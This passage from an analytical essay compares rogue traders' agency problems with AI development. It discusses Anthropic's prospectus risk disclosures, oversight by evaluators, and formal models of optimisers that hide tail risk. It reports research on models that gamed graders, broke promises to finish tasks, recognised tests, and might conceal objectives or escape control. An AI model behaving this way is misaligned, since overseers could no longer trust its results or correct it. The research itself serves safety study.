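In this comparison, an AI developer is the model's employer, but it also resembles the trader, because it earns the profits from a new model while the public bears part of the harm from any disaster. Either role could give the developer an incentive to ignore rare failures.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described both problems in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that misbehaving models could undermine this work. It also warned that it may become less able to measure models' alignment, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including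 by concealing their objectives.

A bank would be in a similar position if its traders ran a growing part of the department that checks their trades, as Leeson did at Barings. Unlike Barings, Anthropic has identified the weakness and told its investors about it, so if it tolerates the risk, it does so knowingly.

Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a disaster. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic's IPO prospectus covers AI's risks to the company's shareholders but omits the risks its products pose to everyone else. This omission is normal because a prospectus is written for investors. Chakravorti wanted Anthropic to publish a second document on risks to the public, partly because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests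 against those of other people.

Most AI developers are better funded than the bank with $5 billion. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A company with that much could pay for most accidents. Its owners would escape part of the cost only if the damage exceeded everything the company had, or if the victims could not make it pay.

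Suppose a developer is legally liable for the full cost of any disaster it causes, but its shareholders can lose at most $200 billion. Releasing a new model has a 99 percent chance of earning them $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the release is worth $8.9 billion on average, both to the shareholders and to society. If it would cost $2 trillion, the release loses society $10.1 billion on average but still earns the shareholders $7.9 billion.

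Many AI developers also pay their staff partly in shares, so a version of Bebchuk and Spamann's argument applies to them. An employee with 0.01 percent of the shares in this company would gain $790,000 on average from the release with the possible $2 trillion disaster. The shares give the employee a reason to prevent accidents that would damage the company, but no extra reason to prevent damage beyond the company's value. Damage can exceed shareholders' losses in a bank because of its debt, and in an AI company with little debt because the disaster could be so large.

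### Penalties under New York's RAISE Act

A government can make developers bear more of the risk by fining them, but the fines in New York's new law are small. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

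For any company above New York's revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. When the FSA fined UBS over Adoboli's trades, it started from 15 percent of the division's annual revenue. The same percentage of annual revenue would give a starting figure of at least $75 million for a company above the New York threshold.

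As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, the law's definition of a catastrophic risk covers certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

However, the cap limits penalties for breaking the Act's rules, not compensation for a disaster. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the penalty applies to failures such as not publishing a required document. The state's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which might cost a developer far more than a fine if it interrupted the business. The Act gives the public no general right to sue under it, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, but people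 harmed by an AI system may have claims under other laws.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to avoid failures even without large fines. Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could expose it to lawsuits, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If an AI agent destroys a business customer's data, the customer can sue, switch to a competitor and tell others. A company could lose a lot this way if its value depends on many years of future sales.

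These pressures work best on failures that happen often enough for customers to notice and that clearly trace to one developer. They are weaker for a failure that has never happened, because customers can't compare developers on it, and a developer that spends heavily to prevent it may look no safer than one that spends nothing. Secrecy weakens them further. For example, New York will receive incident reports from developers but has exempted them from its public records law, so customers may not learn what the reports say.

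The worst AI disasters also differ from a bank failure because the people who run the AI company would be among the victims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An executive who believes that has a personal reason for caution that a bank manager lacks. But the executive's life is a tiny part of what would be lost, so an executive who weighs only personal gains and losses could still take far more risk than the public would accept.

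An executive could also believe that the benefits of AI are worth the danger. The employer would then have estimated the loss and accepted it, but the people who would bear most of that loss have not agreed to the risk.

Competition also complicates the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Amodei called for slower development across the industry in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position.

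This resembles the position of the bank that can't tighten its traders' contracts while its rivals keep the old ones. Suppose five developers contribute equally to the danger. One that pauses alone gives up all its profit from new models and removes at most a fifth of the danger, or less if its customers and staff move to the other four. A developer that cares only about profit would refuse to pause alone, but so might one that cares only about safety, if it believed its rivals were more reckless and it could do more good by staying at the front. Anthropic's decision to drop the commitments therefore reveals little about its motives, though it does show that the company no longer wanted to be bound to pause when others might not.

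### Examiners inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove some kinds of confidential information.

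Such access could help with failures that a developer overlooks, since the evaluators do not share in its profits. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Evaluators could also help with risks that the developer understands but the public would bear, though only if somebody acts on what they publish. A bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change what it does, whereas Anthropic decides what to do about any danger METR describes.

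Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September, before Anthropic announced the details, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the people it would examine, and quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An auditor with similar ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

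METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR greater access afterwards, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted a compliant examiner. Its response to a finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test.

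AI evaluation also differs from banking in how it is funded. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to publish findings that could end the relationship.

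Overseers with legal authority and public funding can fail too. JPMorgan's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank while its London traders were tripling their portfolio. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its standard reports to the regulator, and that the examiners had been slow to follow up when the portfolio exceeded its limits. METR's staff can question Anthropic's employees directly instead of relying on such reports, but they still have to know what to ask.

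## The argument from traders to AI systems, premise by premise

Banks need examiners because a trader's results can hide the risks behind them. At least four writers on finance, economics and technology have argued that an AI system's results can mislead in a similar way, though each was writing about a different problem.

In *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2023) discussed an experiment in which a language model in a simulated trading job used an illegal tip and lied to its manager about it. He compared this with bank scandals. Some bank employees take bad risks or commit fraud to make money, and some only pretend to have made it. Others are under pressure to meet a target that usually goes with making money, and find an easy way to meet it without making any. Wells Fargo, for example, rewarded staff for selling customers extra products because it expected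 such customers to be more loyal and bring in more revenue. Staff found it easier to open accounts without customers' permission, and the bank ended up with millions of fake accounts, most of which earned it nothing.

Jonathan Hall (2024) expressed worry about AI trading systems in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave while on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. He described an imaginary system called Flo that profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, which would give it an incentive to make any shock worse. Nobody would notice this on a normal day. Hall offered this as a thought experiment and did not claim that such systems were already trading.

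In an article on the publisher O'Reilly's website, Q McCallum compared AI agents with rogue traders such as Leeson. McCallum expected companies to give agents too much freedom and too little supervision. An agent might, for example, record sales orders that do not exist, and nobody would notice until an investor or someone reviewing the budget checked whether the orders were real.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argued in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that developers' use of reinforcement learning pushes models towards narrow targets such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He argued that this produces "distorted intelligence", which shows up as cheating, flattery and overconfident wrong answers. He wrote after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

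None of them set out a formal argument, but their comparisons rely on much the same four premises.

1. The principal rewards the agent on a measure that usually tracks the true goal.
2. Some actions raise the measure by moving costs to where it does not register them, because the costs are rare, come late or fall on other people.
3. Strong optimisation finds such actions.
4. The principal cannot see these actions, or does not look for them while scores are good.

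If all four are true, high scores are weak evidence of good conduct. For example, suppose a coding agent maintains customers' databases, and its developer scores it on how many tasks it completes in an hour. Making a backup before each change takes time, so an agent that skips the backup completes more tasks. It looks unusually productive to the developer, but in the rare case that a change goes badly wrong, the customer loses the data.

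A high score is weaker evidence that a system is sound when bad systems often score well too. Suppose the developer initially thinks a new agent has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of skipping backups. A sound agent has a 95 percent chance of reaching the target score, and one that skips backups has a 98 percent chance because it works faster. If the agent reaches the target, the developer should be 79.5 percent confident that it is sound, slightly less than before the test. The score may still be excellent evidence of competence, since an incompetent agent would miss the target.

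### Wanting a reward and being shaped by one

The trader sells default insurance in order to earn a bonus. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that an AI system likewise acts in order to get reward. In the most common kinds of reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded action. Turner gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations at work in those moments concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot might later work out that the button causes the rewards, but its training would have given it no reason to press the button itself.

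Turner also objected to the idea that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that seek reward. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet most people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes.

However, the argument from traders does not need the stronger assumption that AI systems pursue the reward signal for its own sake. If agents that skip backups score higher, training can strengthen the habit even in a model that has no concept of a score. Turner has since stressed that the 2022 argument was about systems that pursue reward in this way, not about systems that find unintended ways to complete a task.

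Selection can also produce models that behave the same way but have very different motives, as Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. One model might score well because it seeks reward. Another might have a long-term goal and behave well in training so that its developer will deploy it. A third might have narrow habits that happen to earn high scores. All of them could reach the maximum score, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one it has trained. Similarly, investors cannot tell from a fund's returns whether its manager is Foster and Young's con artist or their honest but unskilled manager.

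Motive matters more when circumstances change. A bank that abolishes its bonus removes the trader's reason for selling default insurance. A model that has learned a habit of skipping backups may keep skipping them after training, when nobody is calculating a reward. A model that seeks reward might make backups whenever it expects a grader to check for them and skip them otherwise. The developer would see two models with the same score behave differently once customers start using them.

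Researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research developed a test for this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

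| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so most of the change came from the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which became honest. Across 14 other coding tests, the model also came to favour the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made it more responsive to all instructions.

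The researchers ran the same kind of test on an open OpenAI model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Training the model to cheat had made it more sensitive to graders in general.

These results bring AI systems closer to the trader than Turner's argument suggests, because the model's beliefs about its grader changed what it did. However, they come from a capability-focused training run without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 would have behaved. The test also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The pattern is probably not unique to o3, since OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about what the grader will reward without being prompted to.

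Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, partly because a language model has been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the algorithms it was meant to cover, because training can produce a model that has learned how to learn.

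### Costs that training does not register

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2019) compare the rule that assigns an AI system's rewards to an incomplete contract. Such a rule may match what people want in the circumstances its designer considered and fail in others. It leaves things out because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing rules for the foreseeable ones takes effort, and some of what people value cannot be measured. Human contracts have the same gaps, but law and custom fill many of them. A database contractor knows without being told that losing the customer's data is unacceptable, and a court would agree.

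A performance measure can miss a risk without rewarding anyone for taking it. The trader is rewarded because buyers pay for default insurance, so taking the risk is what earns the profit. But a disaster that never occurs in training has no effect on the model, so training neither favours nor corrects a fault that appears only under conditions missing from every training task. In this respect, the model is more like a trader who has never heard of defaults than one who hopes to leave before the next default. It might turn out to be dangerous or safe under those conditions.

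But the risky behaviour may also save effort in ordinary cases, and then training does favour it. Suppose each task earns between 0 and 1 point, and skipping the backup raises the average score by 0.01 but destroys a customer's data once in a million tasks. Over 100,000 training tasks, there is a 90 percent chance that this never happens. If it does happen and the grader notices, the task scores zero, the same as an ordinary failure, so the average penalty is at most a millionth of a point, compared with a gain of a hundredth.

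If the developer would give up 100,000 completed tasks to prevent one such loss, skipping backups does ten times as much harm as good, but training would still reinforce it. The lowest possible score acts like limited liability in a bank because it limits how much the agent can lose. The developer could instead subtract 100,000 points for lost data, but that would help only if the loss occurred in training and the grader recognised it.

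Humans, like machines, can fail to account for rare events. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel Prize-winning founders, nearly collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia. Hall notes that the data behind its risk calculations did not go back to earlier periods of high volatility, such as the 1987 stock market crash.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) presented *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* at Jackson Hole, 21 years after Rajan gave his warning there. The paper gives an example of how an AI system could acquire a similar weakness. A developer trains a trading system to maximise returns for the risk taken, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so holding them would have paid throughout the period. The system may learn to hold long-term bonds rather than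 to balance risk and return. When rates rise, it keeps doing what it learned to do, competently, and loses money.

The system in this example is more like the manager who trusts the rating on a bundle of loans than like Oz, because nobody has hidden anything. An investor could question Oz about the contracts, but a trading system that has never encountered rising rates contains no concealed knowledge for questioning to uncover.

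Language models fall somewhere between the two. Their training data includes accounts of stock market crashes and lost databases, so a coding agent, if asked, may accurately describe the danger of skipping backups. It may still skip them if training has rewarded it for finishing sooner.

### Smarter agents and worse outcomes

Stronger optimisation might make matters worse because it tries more strategies. If one strategy in 10,000 raises the score by hiding some harm, an agent that tries 100 strategies at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 100,000 is almost certain to. Training will then reinforce that strategy if it scores higher than the honest ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four environments that contained deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being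 told to.

Markets can partly replace a clever agent's search for the best strategy. Hall points out that capital moves to whichever traders perform best, so successful strategies grow at the expense of the alternatives. If investors moved their money to the winners, a hundred managers who each stumbled on a strategy would produce the same result as one who searched for the best.

A model has to try a strategy before training can reward it, though. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them. Optimisation strong enough to find every hidden shortcut is therefore an idealisation, but training gets closer to it as developers train models for longer and on more varied tasks.

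The economist Robin Hanson has challenged the premise in a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who described in 2019 how AI could lead to disaster without a sudden takeover. Christiano argued that trial and error works for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. It can find ways to persuade a voter to support a candidate, but it cannot help the voter decide whether that candidate would create the kind of society the voter wants. As AI becomes more powerful, institutions would get better at raising profits or reducing complaints to the police, and these measures would become less reliable signs of what they were meant to track. Christiano also feared that some AI systems would come to seek influence, perform well on every test to gain it, and eventually fail together in a way that people could not reverse.

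Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the large economic literature on agency does not support this. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still predict only modest losses for the principal.

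Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable advisers. Hanson expected the benefits and costs of delegation to grow roughly in proportion, so a principal who gets twice as much done also loses about twice as much to the agent. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

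Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. In nearly all agency models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, but not which one the agent chose. A bank in such a model knows that its trader might be selling default insurance. Many people who fear accidents with advanced AI expect a system to find a harmful action its developer never thought of. Because these models assume that this cannot happen, they are not evidence that it won't. Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and, after asking several specialists, found two.

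They also thought Hanson had misread Christiano. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents, the extra income agents earn because their principals cannot see everything they do. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could accumulate them and later use the resulting influence against people. An agency model might estimate how much an agent collects in rents each year, but it does not cover what happens if the agent uses them against the principal.

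Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that people can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and that principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents could do. If this made a large difference, he argued, economists would have had good reason to include it in their models. He added that his claim was about the burden of proof. He has a case on that narrower point, because Carlier and Davidson showed that the literature barely covers the question, not that it supports Christiano.

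Stuart Armstrong (2019) took up the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the protector who was supposed to govern for him. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and other institutions can punish, and that agents have taken everything where those institutions are weak. On this view, Hanson's conclusion would apply to AI only if institutions could detect and punish abuses by very capable systems.

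A reader of Armstrong's article objected that a list of deposed child rulers proves little, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. It would be more useful to compare the rates. If child rulers lost their thrones no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability between principal and agent does not matter much. Armstrong's examples do show that an agency relationship can fail completely, which Hanson's summary of the literature might lead someone to doubt.

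The trading cases suggest that what an agent can do matters more than how clever it is. The manager in Foster and Young's theorem has no skill, only permission to sell options. Strict limits and a settlement office outside the trader's control would have made it harder for even a brilliant trader to ruin Barings than it was for Leeson. But the two are hard to separate in AI, because a more capable model can often do things its developer did not know were possible.

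Greater ability also gives a system honest ways to raise its score. A coding agent that can make a backup in a second gains almost nothing by skipping it. Levine lists the difficulty of making money among the causes of bank scandals, and employees who could easily meet their targets would have less reason to cheat. But developers tend to give better models harder tasks, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect harder tasks to make it more difficult to reward only the intended behaviour. Whether smarter systems behave worse may therefore depend on whether graders improve as fast as the tasks get harder.

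### Copying, replaying and inspecting the agent

An AI developer can examine its agent in ways that no bank can. It can make thousands of copies of a model, return each to the same starting point and change one detail at a time, whereas a bank cannot rerun 2007 to see what a trader would have done with a different bonus. The experiment with o3 depended on this, because it gave copies of the same model different beliefs about what would be rewarded. A developer can also read the reasoning the model writes down as it works and record every calculation inside it.

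Copying also makes a track record far more informative. If a model completes three million representative tasks without a disaster, its developer can be 95 percent confident that its true disaster rate is below one in a million. Ten thousand copies could complete those tasks in five hours if each task took a minute. Foster and Young's skilled manager, who beats the benchmark by 3 percent a year, needs about a century to give equally strong evidence of skill.

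That calculation depends mainly on the tests being representative. Three million tests on healthy databases will not detect a fault that appears only when a disk is nearly full. The developer has to think of that condition, or at least write tests varied enough to include it by accident.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues encountered the problem when they stated the grader's preference openly instead of teaching it through documents. One model gave the right answer, siding with users, because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, which was the motive the test was meant to detect.

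*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by the economists Eric Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, studies a principal who wants to test an AI system's alignment before delegating a task to it. How much the tests reveal depends on whether the system can tell them from real tasks. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of the cases it believes to be real. If it has no memory of earlier trials and cannot distinguish one real task from 99 tests, its chance of passing all the tests is about 0.003 percent. If it can always recognise a test, it passes every one, and the developer learns nothing about how it would behave on the real task.

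Even a complete recording may not help if nobody can understand it. Brunnermeier argues that delegating to an AI agent goes beyond the familiar agency problem. A trader and a bank examiner may know different facts, but they share concepts such as default and leverage, so the trader could explain the position if forced to. An AI system may act on patterns that nobody can translate into human concepts, which Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

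Written reasoning helps somewhat, but Brunnermeier points out that it is another output of the model and may not show how the model reached its answer. He presents asymmetric understanding as an extreme case to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. Current language models, which learn from human writing, share more of our concepts than AlphaGo did. The o3 results also show that a developer can learn something about a model's motives from its behaviour without being able to read its internal calculations.

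Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them to decide whether to release a model. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this creates a conflict for a misaligned model, because the conduct that earns the most reward in training may fail the separate check. The protection weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, because the check then becomes part of the performance measure. These methods, like a bank's risk reports, help only if they are used, and a developer who is pleased with the model's scores may not use them.

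The premise that actions are hidden is therefore weaker for AI than for traders when it comes to ordinary faults. A developer that tests carefully should find most of the shortcuts that models take often. It has much less of an advantage over a bank when nobody has imagined the dangerous condition, or when the model behaves differently because it recognises the test.

### The size of the worst loss

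A trader can lose more than the bank owns, but the financial system can absorb the loss in some way. Barings failed, but another bank took it over. When LTCM was close to collapse, the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Much of the loss also goes to whoever took the other side of the trade, so society often loses less than the bank does. A financial crisis can still destroy jobs and businesses on a huge scale, as in 2008, but governments and central banks survived that crisis with the power to repair the damage.

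The same limit applies to many AI systems. A system like Hall's Flo would trade in the same markets as people, under managers who can switch it off, and central banks could respond to a crash it had made worse. McCallum expects AI agents to put more capital at risk than rogue traders have, because companies in every industry will use them, not just investment banks. That would increase the total at risk, but it wouldn't make the losses impossible to recover from.

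Copying a model could make its failures harder to contain. Leeson's habits affected one bank, but a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy, and the same unusual event could trigger it in thousands of companies on the same day. Hall similarly expects AI traders to become more alike over time and so amplify market shocks. On a larger scale, Christiano fears a failure that people could not reverse in a society that has handed most of its important work to AI systems.

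People disagree about whether that could happen. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. Hanson argued in 2019 that it was too early to work on the problem, because nobody yet knew the details of the systems. Waiting, as he advised, is reasonable for the kind of losses banks suffer. Trading firms have tightened their controls after each scandal, and a software company can start making backups after it loses a customer's data. But waiting for the first failure is a poor plan if that failure could leave people unable to correct the next one.

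## Formal models of an optimiser that hides or ignores risk

Hanson asked anyone who thinks AI radically changes the agency problem to show why. Several researchers have since built mathematical models in which a strong optimiser takes risks that its principal would refuse. In most of these models, the agent takes the risks because they do not count against its score, and it does not deceive anyone.

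### Attributes that the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with several attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a measure that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that measure.

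Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system might take the following path.

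| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measure is a good guide at first because the system starts with little revenue and engagement. After the middle stage, the measure keeps rising while the true value falls.

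Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes eventually settle at some state, every attribute missing from the measure ends at its lowest possible level. In the example that level is zero, so the loss is modest. They also identified conditions under which the loss has no upper limit, whichever attributes the measure includes. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do great damage.

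Tail risk can be the omitted attribute. Suppose a bank judges a trader by the premiums from selling default insurance. Claims average 5 percent of the cover a year. Buyers pay 8 percent for the first $50 million, 4 percent for the next $50 million and 2 percent for the rest.

| Cover sold | Premiums per year | Average claims per year | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $4 million | $2.5 million | +$1.5 million |
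| $100 million | $6 million | $5 million | +$1 million |
| $200 million | $8 million | $10 million | −$2 million |
| $1 billion | $24 million | $50 million | −$26 million |

The first $50 million is good business, so premiums look like a sensible measure when the bank adopts them. But total premiums rise with every sale, so a trader who maximises them will keep selling as long as anyone will buy.

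This trader need not be dishonest, or even know that claims matter to the bank. But the model does not fit tail risk perfectly, because the omitted attributes decline steadily and visibly. One solution that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose relies on this visibility, because the person replaces the measure at regular intervals, depending on how the world has changed. A bank that sees only premiums would not know when to do that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that any gain in the measure is a real gain if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, but they acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

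### Picking the best of many strategies

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) models an AI system that searches a large set of strategies and picks the one with the highest apparent return, adjusted for the risks it can estimate. A small share of the strategies are unethical, which here means that customers, regulators or others may later impose a penalty such as a boycott or a fine. The system has no information about which strategies these are. The model also covers rare disasters if the loss from a disaster replaces the penalty.

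If unethical strategies do as well on average as the others after penalties, they must look better before penalties. One example is selling fairly priced disaster insurance, as Foster and Young's unskilled manager does.

Picking the best strategy magnifies this advantage. Beale and colleagues measured the effect with an "unethical odds ratio", which divides the odds that the system picks an unethical strategy by the odds that a random pick would be unethical. With a ratio of 10, the system has about a 35 percent chance of picking an unethical strategy if 5 percent of strategies are unethical, and about a 9 percent chance if 1 percent are.

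The size of the ratio depends on how apparent returns are distributed across strategies. Suppose they follow a bell curve, 5 percent of the strategies are unethical, and the apparent returns of these are half a standard deviation higher on average. The chance that the optimiser picks an unethical strategy is about 20 percent with a thousand strategies, 36 percent with a million and 51 percent with a billion. It approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows, even though the unethical share stays at 5 percent. This happens because the best honest strategies have very similar returns, so a small advantage is enough to beat them.

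Fat tails weaken the effect. In this model, the term means that a few strategies have apparent returns far above all the rest, which is different from the tail risk of a large loss. The winner then usually leads by a wide margin, and a small average advantage rarely changes which strategy wins. For one common family of fat-tailed distributions, Beale and colleagues showed that the odds ratio approaches

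(1 + γ)^ν

as the number of strategies grows. Here γ is the extra variability of unethical strategies' returns, and ν is higher when the tail is thinner. The average advantage does not appear in the formula at all. If ν is 7 and unethical returns are 5 percent more variable, the ratio is about 1.4, and a 5 percent share of unethical strategies becomes a 7 percent chance of picking one. If their returns are 50 percent more variable, the ratio is about 17 and the chance is 47 percent.

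These results assume that the strategies' returns are independent. A million slight variations on one honest strategy would amount to far fewer than a million independent strategies, so the effect would be smaller. The model also assumes that the proportion of unethical strategies does not shrink as the search widens. Beale and colleagues defend this by arguing that almost any ethical strategy presumably has an unethical version that is slightly more profitable.

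Based on this model, Beale and colleagues advise regulators to inspect the strategies with the highest apparent returns first, because unethical strategies are concentrated there. If 30 percent of the top strategies were unethical and the odds ratio were 10, only about 4 percent of all strategies would be unethical.

### Losses beyond the agent's budget

An AI agent can acquire something like limited liability without anyone intending it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), the agent has a budget that grows with each reward and shrinks with each loss, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent therefore loses only what is left, though the principal may bear the whole loss.

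Their example is an AI assistant helping someone with a difficult problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. A satisfied reaction adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can choose from three replies.

- It can ask for more detail, which always gets a neutral reaction.
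- It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90 percent chance of satisfying the person and a 10 percent chance of leaving them dissatisfied.
- It can give an extremely detailed answer, which has a 95 percent chance of satisfying the person and a 5 percent chance of leaving them very dissatisfied.

Suppose there is one round left and satisfaction stands at 10.

| Reply | Average value to the person | Average value to the assistant |
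|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer would serve the person best. But the assistant would lose the same 10 points for either bad reaction, so it chooses the answer that is half as likely to cause one. With one round left, it would make the same choice at any satisfaction level below 50.

Increasing the penalty for the worst reaction would have no effect, because the assistant would still lose only 10 points even if the penalty were a million. If the developer instead raised the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9, the assistant would ask for more detail. This works because asking for detail never leads to either of the reactions that the extremely detailed answer can produce.

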